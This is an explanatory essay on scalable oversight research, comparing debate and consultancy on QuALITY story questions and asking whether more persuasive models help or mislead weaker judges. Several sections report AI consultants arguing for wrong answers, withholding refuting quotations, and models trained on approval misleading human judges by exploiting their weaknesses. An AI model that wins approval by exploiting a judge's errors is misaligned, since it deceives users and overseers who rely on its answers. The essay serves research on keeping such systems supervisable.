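# Whether stronger AI models help or mislead weaker judges

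## The question and the terms it needs

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that asks how a weaker party can check the work of a stronger AI system. The weaker party may be a person who lacks the training or time for the task, or a smaller model standing in for such a person. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) wanted supervision that stays reliable as models reach and then surpass human-level performance. Developers train models on people's judgments of their outputs, and users act on similar judgments every day, so it matters whether those judgments get better or worse as models improve. A more capable model can show the person checking it more of the relevant evidence, but it can also make a wrong answer harder to spot.

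Two studies from 2024 suggest opposite answers to whether stronger models help or mislead weaker judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for opposing answers and found that judges picked the correct answer more often as the models became more persuasive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on a stand-in for human approval and found that people then accepted more of the models' answers, although hardly any more of the answers were correct. Akbir Khan, Ethan Perez and Samuel Bowman co-wrote both papers, which both use QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long stories.

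Both results can be true. Khan and colleagues also tested a single model arguing without an opponent, and judges became less accurate as the model became more persuasive. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the finding of Wen and colleagues. They found that the training code cut the stories so short that most no longer contained the answer. When they repaired one of the three set-ups and used a newer model, training raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the experiment with human judges. Both 2024 studies used models that are now several generations old.

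### Judges, consultants and debaters

Suppose a tenant's landlord refuses to return her deposit, and she wants to know whether her forty-page lease allows this. She is the judge, meaning the party who knows less and has to decide. The strong model can draw on the whole lease and a good deal of housing law.

In direct answering, the tenant decides without help. Experimenters use this as the baseline that any form of assistance should beat. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer, and the tenant may question it before accepting or rejecting that answer. The experimenter usually assigns the answer and makes it the wrong one half the time. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to argue for. Debate adds a second model that argues for the opposite answer, and the tenant picks a side after reading both. In the proposer-and-critic form of debate, one model gives an answer and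 another assesses or attacks it.

Ordinary use of a chatbot looks most like open consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer to the judge in a consultancy. Assigned consultancy is deliberately harsher than everyday use. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) describe it as a simulation of the worst case in training, where the people giving feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. They also concede that a consultant who is wrong half the time is an easy baseline for debate to beat.

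So far the tenant's verdict affects only her own deposit. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns verdicts like hers into a training signal. A developer collects many people's ratings of a model's outputs and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The developer then adjusts the first model until its outputs score well with the reward model. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works the same way, but an AI judge supplies the reward.

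This chain can fail in two ways. The reward model may have quirks that people do not share, and a model that exploits them tends to produce text that a human reader rejects at once. Or the reward model may have learned the readers' own weaknesses, such as a tendency to trust confident prose with statistics in it, so that a model that exploits it also fools the readers. Wen and colleagues set out to test for the second failure, which is more dangerous because nobody notices it. Judge hacking is the general term for gaining approval by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being correct.

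### What "stronger" can mean

Researchers call a model stronger, or more persuasive, for largely unrelated reasons. Persuasiveness is how often the model wins the judge's verdict, which can be measured without knowing the correct answer. There are at least three ways to raise it.

One way to strengthen a debater is to use a more capable base model. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between 20 debaters and found that the choice of base model was the strongest indicator of how persuasive a debater was.

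Another way is to select more strictly among the same model's outputs, without further training. In best-of-N sampling, the model produces N outputs, a scoring model rates them, and the user sees only the top-rated one. Khan and colleagues sampled up to 32 candidate arguments per turn and kept the one that GPT-4-Turbo, prompted to anticipate the judge, scored highest.

The remaining way is to train the model on approval, as RLHF and RLAIF do, which changes the model itself. "Optimisation" here means any process that selects outputs or trains a model to win more approval from a judge.

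The sizes of these effects differ, at least for political opinion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to change the views of nearly 77,000 people in Britain. They estimated that each tenfold increase in training computation added 1.59 percentage points of opinion change. Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies added 2.32 points on open-source models, but only about 0.6 on average across the developers' own finished models. Two releases of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in scale and to differ only in the training applied after the base model was built, were 3.50 points apart. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Because several different changes can make a model more persuasive, a gain in persuasiveness does not by itself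 identify what was changed. The study did not measure how well people judge whether an answer is correct, so its results do not establish what happens to judge accuracy.

A finding about selection may not hold for training. Suppose a model produces a particular kind of misleading argument once in a thousand attempts. With 16 samples, the chance that at least one contains it is about 1.6%, so the judge will rarely see it, however highly the scorer rates it. With a thousand samples, the chance is 63%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes more generally that drawing more samples makes it easier to find outputs that exploit a scorer's errors. Training isn't limited by the model's initial rate, because once the reward favours the argument, each update can make it more common, until it appears in most answers.

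*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, yet can do worse than a less accurate one in RLHF. In experiments, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared the two methods by how far each had shifted the distribution of outputs from the starting model's. By this measure, reinforcement learning was slower than best-of-N both to improve the outputs and to degrade them. Larger models gained less true quality from optimisation than smaller ones, but the gap between the reward model's score and true quality was about the same.

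A better base model and better selection of arguments can affect the judge differently. Kenton and colleagues found that choosing the best of four arguments appeared to raise a debater's Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses, without making the judge significantly more accurate. They trained no models, and they call their results only a proxy for how debate would fare as a training method.

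### Why approval can rise while nothing improves

Judge accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that match the known correct answer. It hides two different abilities, which have their own rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts as correct. If *p* is the share of the model's answers that are correct, then

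approval = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR

because every approved answer is either a correct one that the judge accepted or a wrong one that the judge accepted. Judge accuracy swaps the last term for the wrong answers the judge rejected:

judge accuracy = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × (1 − FPR)

Now suppose a developer trains a model and sees approval climb from 60% to 70%. Two quite different histories fit that rise (the figures are invented):

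| | Before training | After: wrong answers more convincing | After: more answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct (*p*) | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Approval | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Judge accuracy | 70% | 60% | 75% |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 33% | 43% | 14% |

In the middle column, the model has not improved at the task. It still answers half the questions correctly, and the whole gain in approval comes from wrong answers that are now approved. A developer who looks only at the approval figure cannot distinguish this column from the one beside it.

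The formula is an old one from diagnostic testing, where an imperfect test has to yield an estimate of how common a condition is; *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the classical misclassification relationship. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, they show, the share of answers the judge approves overstates the share that is correct whenever the latter is below 75%, and understates it above that. Their remedy is to measure both rates on a sample that people have labelled, then solve for *p*:

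*p* = (approval − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This correction works as long as the rates stay the same, but optimisation against the judge may change them. In the middle column of the table, a developer who measured the rates before training and applied them afterwards would compute (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.80 − 0.40), or 75% correct, when the true figure is 50%. The developer would conclude that the model had improved when it had not, so anyone who trains on approval has to measure the false positive rate again after training.

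Published figures do not always fit the formula directly. Wen and colleagues computed the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out some wrong answers.

The value of *p* also depends on the arrangement. It is 50% in assigned consultancy, because the experimenter assigns the wrong answer half the time. In the open consultancies of Kenton and colleagues, the model chose the correct answer on 88% of the questions whose source text the judge could not see. A judge who always accepted the consultant's answer would score 50% in assigned consultancy and 88% on those open consultancy questions. Judge accuracy is therefore not directly comparable between the two arrangements, and high accuracy under open consultancy may reflect the consultant's accuracy more than the judge's ability to spot wrong answers.

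### Questions with known answers, judges with a handicap

Computing a false positive rate requires knowing which answers are wrong. In the situations that motivate this research, nobody on hand knows that. Experimenters get round this with a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. They pick a task where the model's ability lies between that of ordinary participants and that of experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts mark the result only at the end. Bowman and colleagues give the example of people without clinical training who try, without consulting clinicians or the medical literature, to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to people who commission software from a model in plain language and cannot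 reliably check what it produces.

Experts are expensive, so most studies replace them with an answer key. On QuALITY, several readers without a time limit have already determined which option is right. On programming problems, a program counts as correct if it passes every test in a prepared set. Relying on a key narrows the range of questions a study can use. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, the Oxford researcher Sandra Wachter objects that the debate experiments used questions with clearly right or wrong answers, while many real questions have no such answers. She is right about the range, and the tenant's lease may well raise one of those questions. But without a key, researchers can't tell whether the model has informed a judge or misled them.

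The judge must also be weak in some controlled way, and that control can easily fail. Bowman and colleagues gave participants five minutes to answer a question about a story that ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. One of the five participants still answered 89% correctly without the model, against 49% for the others. The researchers left that person out of the results as too accurate to represent a weak supervisor.

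Most studies make the judge weaker in one of two ways. With an information gap, the judge lacks a text or fact that the strong model has, like a tenant who has never seen her lease. Khan and colleagues created this gap by hiding the story from the judge and letting the debaters quote from it. With a reasoning gap, the judge sees the same material as the model but is worse at working out the answer, like a tenant who has read her lease but can't see how one clause limits another. Kenton and colleagues created this gap by having smaller models judge a larger one on mathematics, logic and science questions. Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who proposed debate in 2018, put the issue to Quanta Magazine as a question: "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?"

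A time limit makes it harder to tell whether a judge lacked information or ability. The judges in the study by Wen and colleagues could read the story but had only three minutes, so a wrong verdict might mean that they never reached the relevant passage, or that they read a flawed argument and didn't spot the flaw.

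## Two opposing debaters: why judge accuracy rose with persuasiveness

In many of Khan and colleagues' runs, the debaters and the judge were the same model, GPT-4-Turbo, and the judge's only disadvantage was that it couldn't read the story. The study won a Best Paper award at ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference.

### Three rounds over a hidden story

The stories are science fiction from Project Gutenberg, an online library of free books. Most date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so the human judges were unlikely to have read them. A typical story is about 7,000 tokens long, or roughly 5,000 words. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that were answered correctly by every reader with unlimited time and by fewer than half of the readers given 45 seconds. They also cut each question's four options to two, the correct answer and the wrong answer that readers had rated the best distractor,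 so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

Each debate lasted three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time, seeing only what the other had written in earlier rounds. They were instructed to make the case for their own answer first, then attack the opponent's case, then reply to the opponent's attack. A program marked every quotation that matched the story word for word. AI judges did worse when the debaters had to argue without quotations. Both debaters received the same instructions apart from the answer to defend, so the prompt did not indicate which answer was wrong.

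A second debater can show the judge that a real quotation doesn't support the answer it is used to defend. In one published debate, the question was what part a girl called Teena plays in the first two chapters of a story. The correct answer was that she joins her neighbour Eddie on a hike to look for uranium and has lunch with him. The wrong answer was that she joins him on a hike where he teaches her about isotopes. The debater defending the wrong answer quoted Eddie's explanation of isotopes, which is in the story. Its opponent replied that Eddie gives this explanation at dinner, after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking him for it. The judge chose the correct answer with 85% confidence.

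Consultancies also lasted three rounds, and the judge could ask a question after each argument. The consultant had up to 300 words per round, so that the judge had about as much to read as in a debate. One consultant had to defend a wrong answer about why nobody in a small town has heard of a man called Haron Gorka. It argued that he was using a false name, and quoted the post office worker and the police, who did not recognise the name. The judge asked whether Gorka might be a visitor from another planet, which was the correct answer. The consultant replied that the text didn't support this, but left out a line in which a character describes centuries of travel between star systems. The judge leaned towards the wrong answer, with 55% confidence.

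### What the judges got right

Khan and colleagues hired 30 people as judges and kept 21 after a trial period. To avoid relying on an answer key, they selected judges for agreement with the other judges and for the quality of their written explanations. In the main test, the 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The AI judges answered the same questions. For both human and AI judges, the debaters and consultants were GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling.

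| Help the judge received | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| A consultant who defends the wrong answer half the time | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |
| The story itself | at least 89% (estimate) | 93% |

Two of the human figures come from outside the main test. The 60% comes from a separate batch of 24 questions. The QuALITY paper reported the 89% for people who answered its hard questions after reading the text. Khan and colleagues expected people to do at least as well on their stricter selection of questions.

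The AI judges gained little from a consultant but much more from debate. On a larger set of 400 questions, debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between an AI judge with no help and one that had the story. Human judges gained from both arrangements, but they also did better with debate, whether they questioned the models themselves or only read a finished transcript. They were also more often right when they were confident. When Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts on finished debates that judges had given with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

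The researchers then read the transcripts behind all 161 wrong verdicts by human judges. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the decisive evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer, as happened with Haron Gorka. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater with the correct answer chose its quotations badly. These errors suggest that a stronger debater, which searches the story better, will find the quotation that the weaker one missed, while a stronger consultant can also find more passages that seem to support a wrong answer. In a consultancy, nobody will produce the passage that refutes that answer.

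### A tournament of 20 debaters

To test this idea, Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters of varying strength from four models: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. They strengthened most of these with best-of-N sampling, which generates several candidate arguments and keeps the one a scoring model rates highest. The scoring model, which also had no access to the story, received each candidate argument with a stock reply from an imaginary opponent and estimated how likely a judge was to favor that argument.

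Some debaters used critique-and-refinement, alone or with best-of-N. A critic model that could see the story wrote up to 16 critiques of a draft argument, a scoring model picked the most helpful one, and the debater used it to rewrite the argument. Critique-and-refinement helped less than best-of-N. The researchers concluded that writing a useful critique is harder than recognising a good argument.

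Selection alone could greatly increase a debater's win rate. GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 won 77% of verdicts against plain GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving at about 16 samples, and its best-of-16 and best-of-32 versions won almost equally often against each other.

Every debater met four others. Each match covered 291 questions, and the two debaters argued each question twice, swapping answers in between, so that neither profited from having the easier side. GPT-4-Turbo judged. Raw win rates from such a tournament are hard to compare, because some debaters faced weaker opponents. Khan and colleagues therefore converted them into Elo ratings, the system that chess federations use. If debater 1 has rating *E*₁ and debater 2 has rating *E*₂, then

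expected win rate of debater 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

Debaters with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one. The researchers fixed plain Claude 2.1 at zero and searched for the ratings whose predicted win rates came closest to the observed ones. Across all the AI judges, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 was rated 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 was rated −60. By the formula, GPT-4-Turbo should win about 76% of verdicts when the two debate each other.

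### The advantage of defending the correct answer

Khan and colleagues used the answer key to see how the ratings related to truth. They treated each debater as two players, one defending the correct answer, with rating *E*_correct, and one defending the wrong answer, with rating *E*_incorrect.

Now let a debater argue against a copy of itself, an arrangement called self-play. One copy defends the correct answer and the other defends the wrong one, so the judge is right exactly when the first copy wins. Putting the two ratings into the Elo formula gives

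judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_incorrect − *E*_correct)/400))

The judge's accuracy depends only on the gap between the two ratings, since the debater's overall level is the same for both copies and cancels out. With no gap, the judge is right 50% of the time. A gap of 100 points raises this to 64%, because 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)) is about 0.64, and a gap of 200 points raises it to 76%.

So a debater can become much more persuasive without making the judge any more accurate. The table below uses invented ratings to compare three ways a developer could improve one debater. The win rate against the original debater is averaged over both assignments, as in the tournament.

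| | Original | Both ratings rise equally | Gap widens | Gap narrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E*_correct | 50 | 200 | 250 | 170 |
| *E*_incorrect | −50 | 100 | 50 | 130 |
| Gap | 100 | 100 | 200 | 40 |
| Win rate against the original | 50% | 69% | 67% | 70% |
| Judge accuracy in self-play | 64% | 64% | 76% | 56% |

The three improved debaters are about equally persuasive, but judge accuracy stays the same with one, rises with another and falls with the third. The third has a slightly higher win rate than the other two, so a developer who looked only at win rates would prefer it.

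Whether more persuasive debaters help therefore depends on whether their ratings rise faster when they defend the correct answer or the incorrect one, which the formula can't predict and an experiment has to measure. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, debaters had higher ratings when they defended the correct answer, and the gap was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. The researchers then ran all 20 debaters in self-play on 400 other questions and found a strong correlation between a debater's overall rating and judge accuracy. By the formula, the 76% accuracy that AI judges reached with the best debaters corresponds to a gap of about 200 points, and the human judges' 88% corresponds to about 350.

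It is less certain why the gap widened. An obvious explanation is that the story holds more evidence for the correct answer than for the wrong one, so searching it well helps a debater more when arguing for the correct answer. Some of the data fit this explanation. Stronger debaters used longer quotations and invented fewer. As the rounds went on, the scoring model also rated the arguments for the correct answer as more convincing and those for the wrong answer as less convincing.

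Another explanation is that debaters sometimes concede when they have to defend a wrong answer. The models had been trained with RLHF, which Khan and colleagues think inclined them to be honest. Concessions make the judge look more accurate, but a less honest debater would not make them. If debaters conceded every time they were assigned the wrong answer, judge accuracy would be 100% and the debate would have tested nothing. To reduce concessions, the researchers chose tempting wrong answers, for which a long story usually offers some support. They also tuned their prompts to raise win rates instead of judge accuracy, since a debater that concedes loses. They tried a version of GPT-4 from before RLHF as well, but it followed instructions too poorly to debate.

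*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were most persuasive when they defended positions that matched their own beliefs, which may also explain why judge accuracy rose. On the QuALITY questions, an AI model with the story in front of it picked the correct answer 93% of the time, so its beliefs were usually true. The tournament therefore cannot separate an advantage for the truth from an advantage for whatever the debater believes. On questions that the strong model gets wrong, an advantage for its beliefs would favour the wrong answer.

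Kenton and colleagues repeated the Elo analysis with one-round debates and reproduced half of the result. All their debaters had a higher rating when arguing for the correct answer than for the wrong one. But the gap did not clearly grow with the overall rating, and judge accuracy rose only marginally with stronger debaters. So the claim that the truth is easier to defend has better support than the claim that this advantage grows as debaters improve.

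### The opposite slope in consultancy

Khan and colleagues strengthened consultants by the same methods, and judge accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Let *w*_correct be the consultant's win rate when it defends the correct answer and *w*_incorrect its win rate when it defends the wrong one. These are the judge's true and false positive rates, and half of the answers are correct, so the earlier formula for judge accuracy becomes

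judge accuracy = ½ (*w*_correct + 1 − *w*_incorrect)

As in debate, accuracy depends on a gap, here between the two win rates.

A consultant might win 80% of the time with correct answers and 50% of the time with wrong ones (these figures are invented too). Judge accuracy is then ½ (0.80 + 0.50), or 65%. If best-of-N raises those win rates to 90% and 75%, the consultant becomes more persuasive on both sides, and its overall win rate climbs from 65% to 82.5%. But judge accuracy drops to ½ (0.90 + 0.25), or 57.5%, because the win rate rises by 25 points on wrong answers and by only 10 on correct ones.

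The consultant argues for a wrong answer in half the cases, so if it wins every time, the judge's accuracy is exactly 50%. If it wins 90 out of 100 cases, at most 50 of those wins can be for correct answers. The judge must therefore have accepted at least 40 wrong answers, which limits accuracy to 60%. Once the win rate is above 50%, each additional percentage point lowers the judge's maximum possible accuracy by one point.

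Self-play debate puts no such ceiling on judge accuracy, because one copy of the model wins and the other loses, so their average win rate is always 50%, however persuasive the model is. A more persuasive consultant gets more answers accepted, whereas a more persuasive debater in self-play faces an equally persuasive opponent, and the judge still has to reject one of them. The ceiling is a property of assigned consultancy, a baseline that other researchers have criticised as too easy to beat.

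The arithmetic sets only an upper limit, so judges could have improved while staying below it. They didn't improve, because best-of-N raised the consultants' win rate more on wrong answers than on correct ones. Khan and colleagues conjecture that RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones, leaving more room to improve on the wrong ones, and that sampling many arguments could let a model find deceptive approaches. Their fitted lines of accuracy against win rate also include a point they did not observe, 50% accuracy at a 100% win rate. The point is correct by definition, but it helps to pull the lines downwards.

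More recent evidence on single persuaders points the same way. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared how well AI models and people persuade others of true and false claims. The models were more persuasive than people, but arguing for the truth gave them a smaller advantage. The study suggests that this advantage may shrink further as AI systems become more persuasive. When participants had little confidence in their initial view, the models were as persuasive for falsehoods as for truths. A judge who lacks the text will often have little confidence too. The study leaves open another explanation, that models are more persuasive when they argue for positions they are biased towards.

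AI judges became slightly more accurate in consultancy when Khan and colleagues extended the conversations to as many as six rounds, perhaps because asking questions made the judges less deferential. Longer debates did not improve accuracy, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy as a judge dropped markedly after the second round.

### Other judges and stronger judges

In the tournament, GPT-4-Turbo both selected the arguments and judged the debates, so best-of-N might only have adapted the arguments to that judge. Khan and colleagues therefore gave the same debates to Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had played no part in the selection. Their accuracy also rose with debater strength, although it was lower than GPT-4-Turbo's at every level.

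They also let a different model, the base version of GPT-4, select the arguments for a GPT-4-Turbo judge. Judge accuracy fell, and its link with debater strength became weaker. In these debates, arguments chosen to suit the judge itself informed it best, though they should have misled it most if selection worked by exploiting the judge's errors.

Human judges had no part in the selection either. In a smaller experiment with 519 verdicts, Khan and colleagues showed people debates and consultancies by two weaker models, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16. As consultants, these models persuaded people less often than GPT-4-Turbo did, and people judged their debates less accurately. So accuracy rose with persuasiveness for human judges too, at least among these models. But people did about equally well with both weaker models, even though AI judges' verdicts put the two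 139 Elo points apart, so win rates with AI judges are an imperfect guide to what persuades people.

A stronger judge helped in debate but made little difference in consultancy. A better judge also widens the spread of ratings, as one match shows. GPT-4-Turbo, using both methods of improvement, debated GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-2. The GPT-4-Turbo debater won 83% of verdicts when GPT-4-Turbo judged and 71% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same transcripts. A judge that detects differences in quality picks the better case more often, and in these debates the better case was usually the correct one. A consultancy has no rival case to compare, so the judge's extra ability helps less.

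Khan and colleagues also had to limit the effect of the AI judges' biases. In a preliminary tournament, GPT-4-Turbo gave higher ratings to debaters instructed to write longer arguments, even when the extra length did not make the arguments better. Debaters could have used this bias to become more persuasive without being right, so the researchers set strict word limits. They also showed the judge every transcript with the answers in both orders, because AI judges tended to favour an answer for its position on the page. Judge accuracy rose with persuasiveness under these safeguards, but the relationship might be different if an optimiser found a bias that nobody had blocked.

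Results with newer judges are mixed. In one comparison from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate between a proposer and a critic improved on consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge, the three with the most capable models.

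### Selection at answer time

Khan and colleagues selected and revised arguments at answer time and did not train any debater to win. They fine-tuned only one debater, a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, to imitate 1,063 arguments by people who had won their debates, and it still ranked below Claude 2.0.

One reader on the forum LessWrong had expected "more persuasive" to mean that the debaters had been trained against the judge. Since they had not been, the reader concluded that the result generalises much less. Another, Ryan, thought that the abstract overstated the findings, which concern one dataset and debaters who know more than otherwise similar judges. Khan and colleagues replied that hidden-story debates are indeed a narrow test, and pointed to their own failed attempts on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. They defended best-of-N, with the judge model doing the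 scoring, as a reasonable approximation of a moderate amount of reinforcement learning, but conceded that actual training would put far more pressure on the judge.

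## Objections and repeat tests where the judge cannot see the text

Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive and less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive, but they never trained a model to persuade. Three other studies also hid QuALITY stories from the judge. One used people as debaters, and the other two trained models to win.

### Competitive debaters and GPT-4

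Consultancy comes from Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates on its debate team, as debaters, consultants and judges. The judge could put questions to the debaters and decided when to stop. At the end, the judge gave a probability for each answer and received a score:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

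Here *p* is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. The logarithm lowers the score sharply for confident mistakes, so judges do best by reporting their real uncertainty. The penalty for extra rounds kept them from prolonging a debate until they had seen most of the story.

The researchers also let GPT-4 take the place of the human debaters and consultants. The judges were always people.

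| Judge accuracy | GPT-4 argues | People argue |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 78% | 84% |
| Consultancy | 80% | 74% |

When people argued, judges were ten points more accurate in debate than in consultancy (*p* = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued, accuracy did not differ detectably between the two. Compared with GPT-4, skilled people raised accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy, the same directions as Khan and colleagues' two slopes. But each slope here has only two data points, and neither GPT-4 result differed significantly from the human results. The team also added consultancy and GPT-4 partway through the study, so the conditions ran at different times. GPT-4 also debated poorly, with about 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeating earlier quotations, against 3% for people.

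Human consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Judges accepted GPT-4's correct answers in 74% of cases. If the human consultants defended correct and wrong answers equally often, their overall figure implies that judges accepted about 88% of their correct answers. On that assumption, the human consultants, who were more skilled, persuaded judges more often than GPT-4 did by about 14 points on correct answers and 27 points on wrong ones. Khan and colleagues' consultants also gained more on wrong answers than on correct ones when best-of-N made them more persuasive.

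Michael and colleagues also looked at why judges went wrong. In 52% of the failed human consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater didn't present important evidence, and in a third the judge ended the debate before the debaters could answer the judge's latest reasoning. More skill should reduce the honest debater's mistakes but also help the dishonest debater, and the study couldn't measure which effect would be larger.

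### Training models to win

Anthropic's first attempt at training debaters did not show a clear relationship between debater strength and judge accuracy. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, used reinforcement learning to train versions of Claude 2 to debate. Each debater wrote a single statement without seeing its opponent's, and its reward was the margin by which the judge preferred its answer. At the same time, the judge learned to predict the correct answers to 1,586 training questions.

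The debaters became more persuasive, and best-of-N sampling added to the gain from training. On 500 held-out questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, which saw only the questions and answer options, stayed at about 67%, so the first judge's improvement did not come from learning to guess. But Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between each judge's accuracy and the strength of the debaters. The judge had improved because it was trained, and there was little sign that stronger debaters helped it. He suspected that the models were not capable enough yet.

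Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, kept the judge fixed while the debaters trained. The debaters were versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that first learned to imitate transcripts from the earlier studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. Each debate had two rounds, and the debaters could not see each other's arguments until the second, when they could reply.

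The training method was a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of outputs without a separate reward model. Given two speeches for the same side of the same question, DPO makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one, while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. The usual form records only which speech is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used how much better it was. If *r*₀ and *r*₁ are the judge's expected confidence in the debater's answer after each speech, the target is

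P(speech 0 is better) = σ(γ(*r*₀ − *r*₁))

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) and γ was 7 for debate. Suppose one speech leaves the judge 80% confident and the other 60%. The target is σ(1.4), or about 80%. With confidences of 62% and 60%, it is only about 53%. Ordinary DPO would treat the first speech as the certain winner in both cases. Training then moves the model's own implied preference towards the target:

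P_model(speech 0 is better) = σ(β[log(π(*s*₀)/π_ref(*s*₀)) − log(π(*s*₁)/π_ref(*s*₁))])

Here π(*s*) is the probability that the model writes speech *s*, π_ref(*s*) is the probability that the starting model writes it, and β, set to 0.5, controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model.

To get the pairs, the researchers had one debater write two versions of its first speech, then two versions of its second speech to follow each. This gives four complete debates for the judge to score. Each first speech appears in two debates, so its reward is the average of their results. Each set of four debates yields three pairs of speeches. This procedure gives the debater no information about which answer is correct.

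The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on verdicts that human judges had given in the two earlier studies. Roughly a tenth of those verdicts were wrong. The fine-tuning was meant to calibrate the judge, so that when it reported 70% confidence it would be right about 70% of the time. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident and agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

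### Where the advantage of debate came from

After DPO, the debater won 67% of its debates against other versions from the same training run, up from 31% before. Judge accuracy in self-play rose by 4 percentage points (*p* < 10⁻⁶). So judge accuracy still rose with debater skill when the skill came from training, at least for a small model and a modest amount of optimisation.

In consultancy, judges were about as accurate with the trained consultant as with the untrained one, although they accepted the trained consultant's answer about half the time, compared with 36% for the untrained one. Arnesen and colleagues then tested two stronger forms of consultancy with the same trained consultants.

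| Arrangement | What the judge sees | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's case | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's case separately; the two verdicts are averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, written without sight of each other | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, with replies | 77% |

Debate is nine points better than single consultancy, but seven of those points don't require debate. Four come from having a case for each side, and three come from reading the cases together. The other two may come from training against an opponent, from the replies, or from both.

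The replies probably contributed little to judges' accuracy, since judges were just as accurate when the researchers trained models for debates of one speech each, where nobody could reply. This doesn't fit well with the theory behind debate, which relies on debaters exposing each other's errors. These judges benefited mainly from seeing that the two sides had unequal evidence.

Training against an opponent changed how the models argued. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had before DPO. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, although this trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The debaters' win rates under an untrained GPT-4o judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under the trained judge. For consultants the correlation was 0.51. The consultants had apparently learned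 habits that appealed to one judge, whereas the debaters' improvements also persuaded a judge they had never trained against.

### A judge that almost always agrees

In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) criticized Khan and colleagues' consultancy results because, by his account, their AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. At that rate, judge accuracy cannot exceed 60%, so part of the falling slope may simply reflect the judge's deference.

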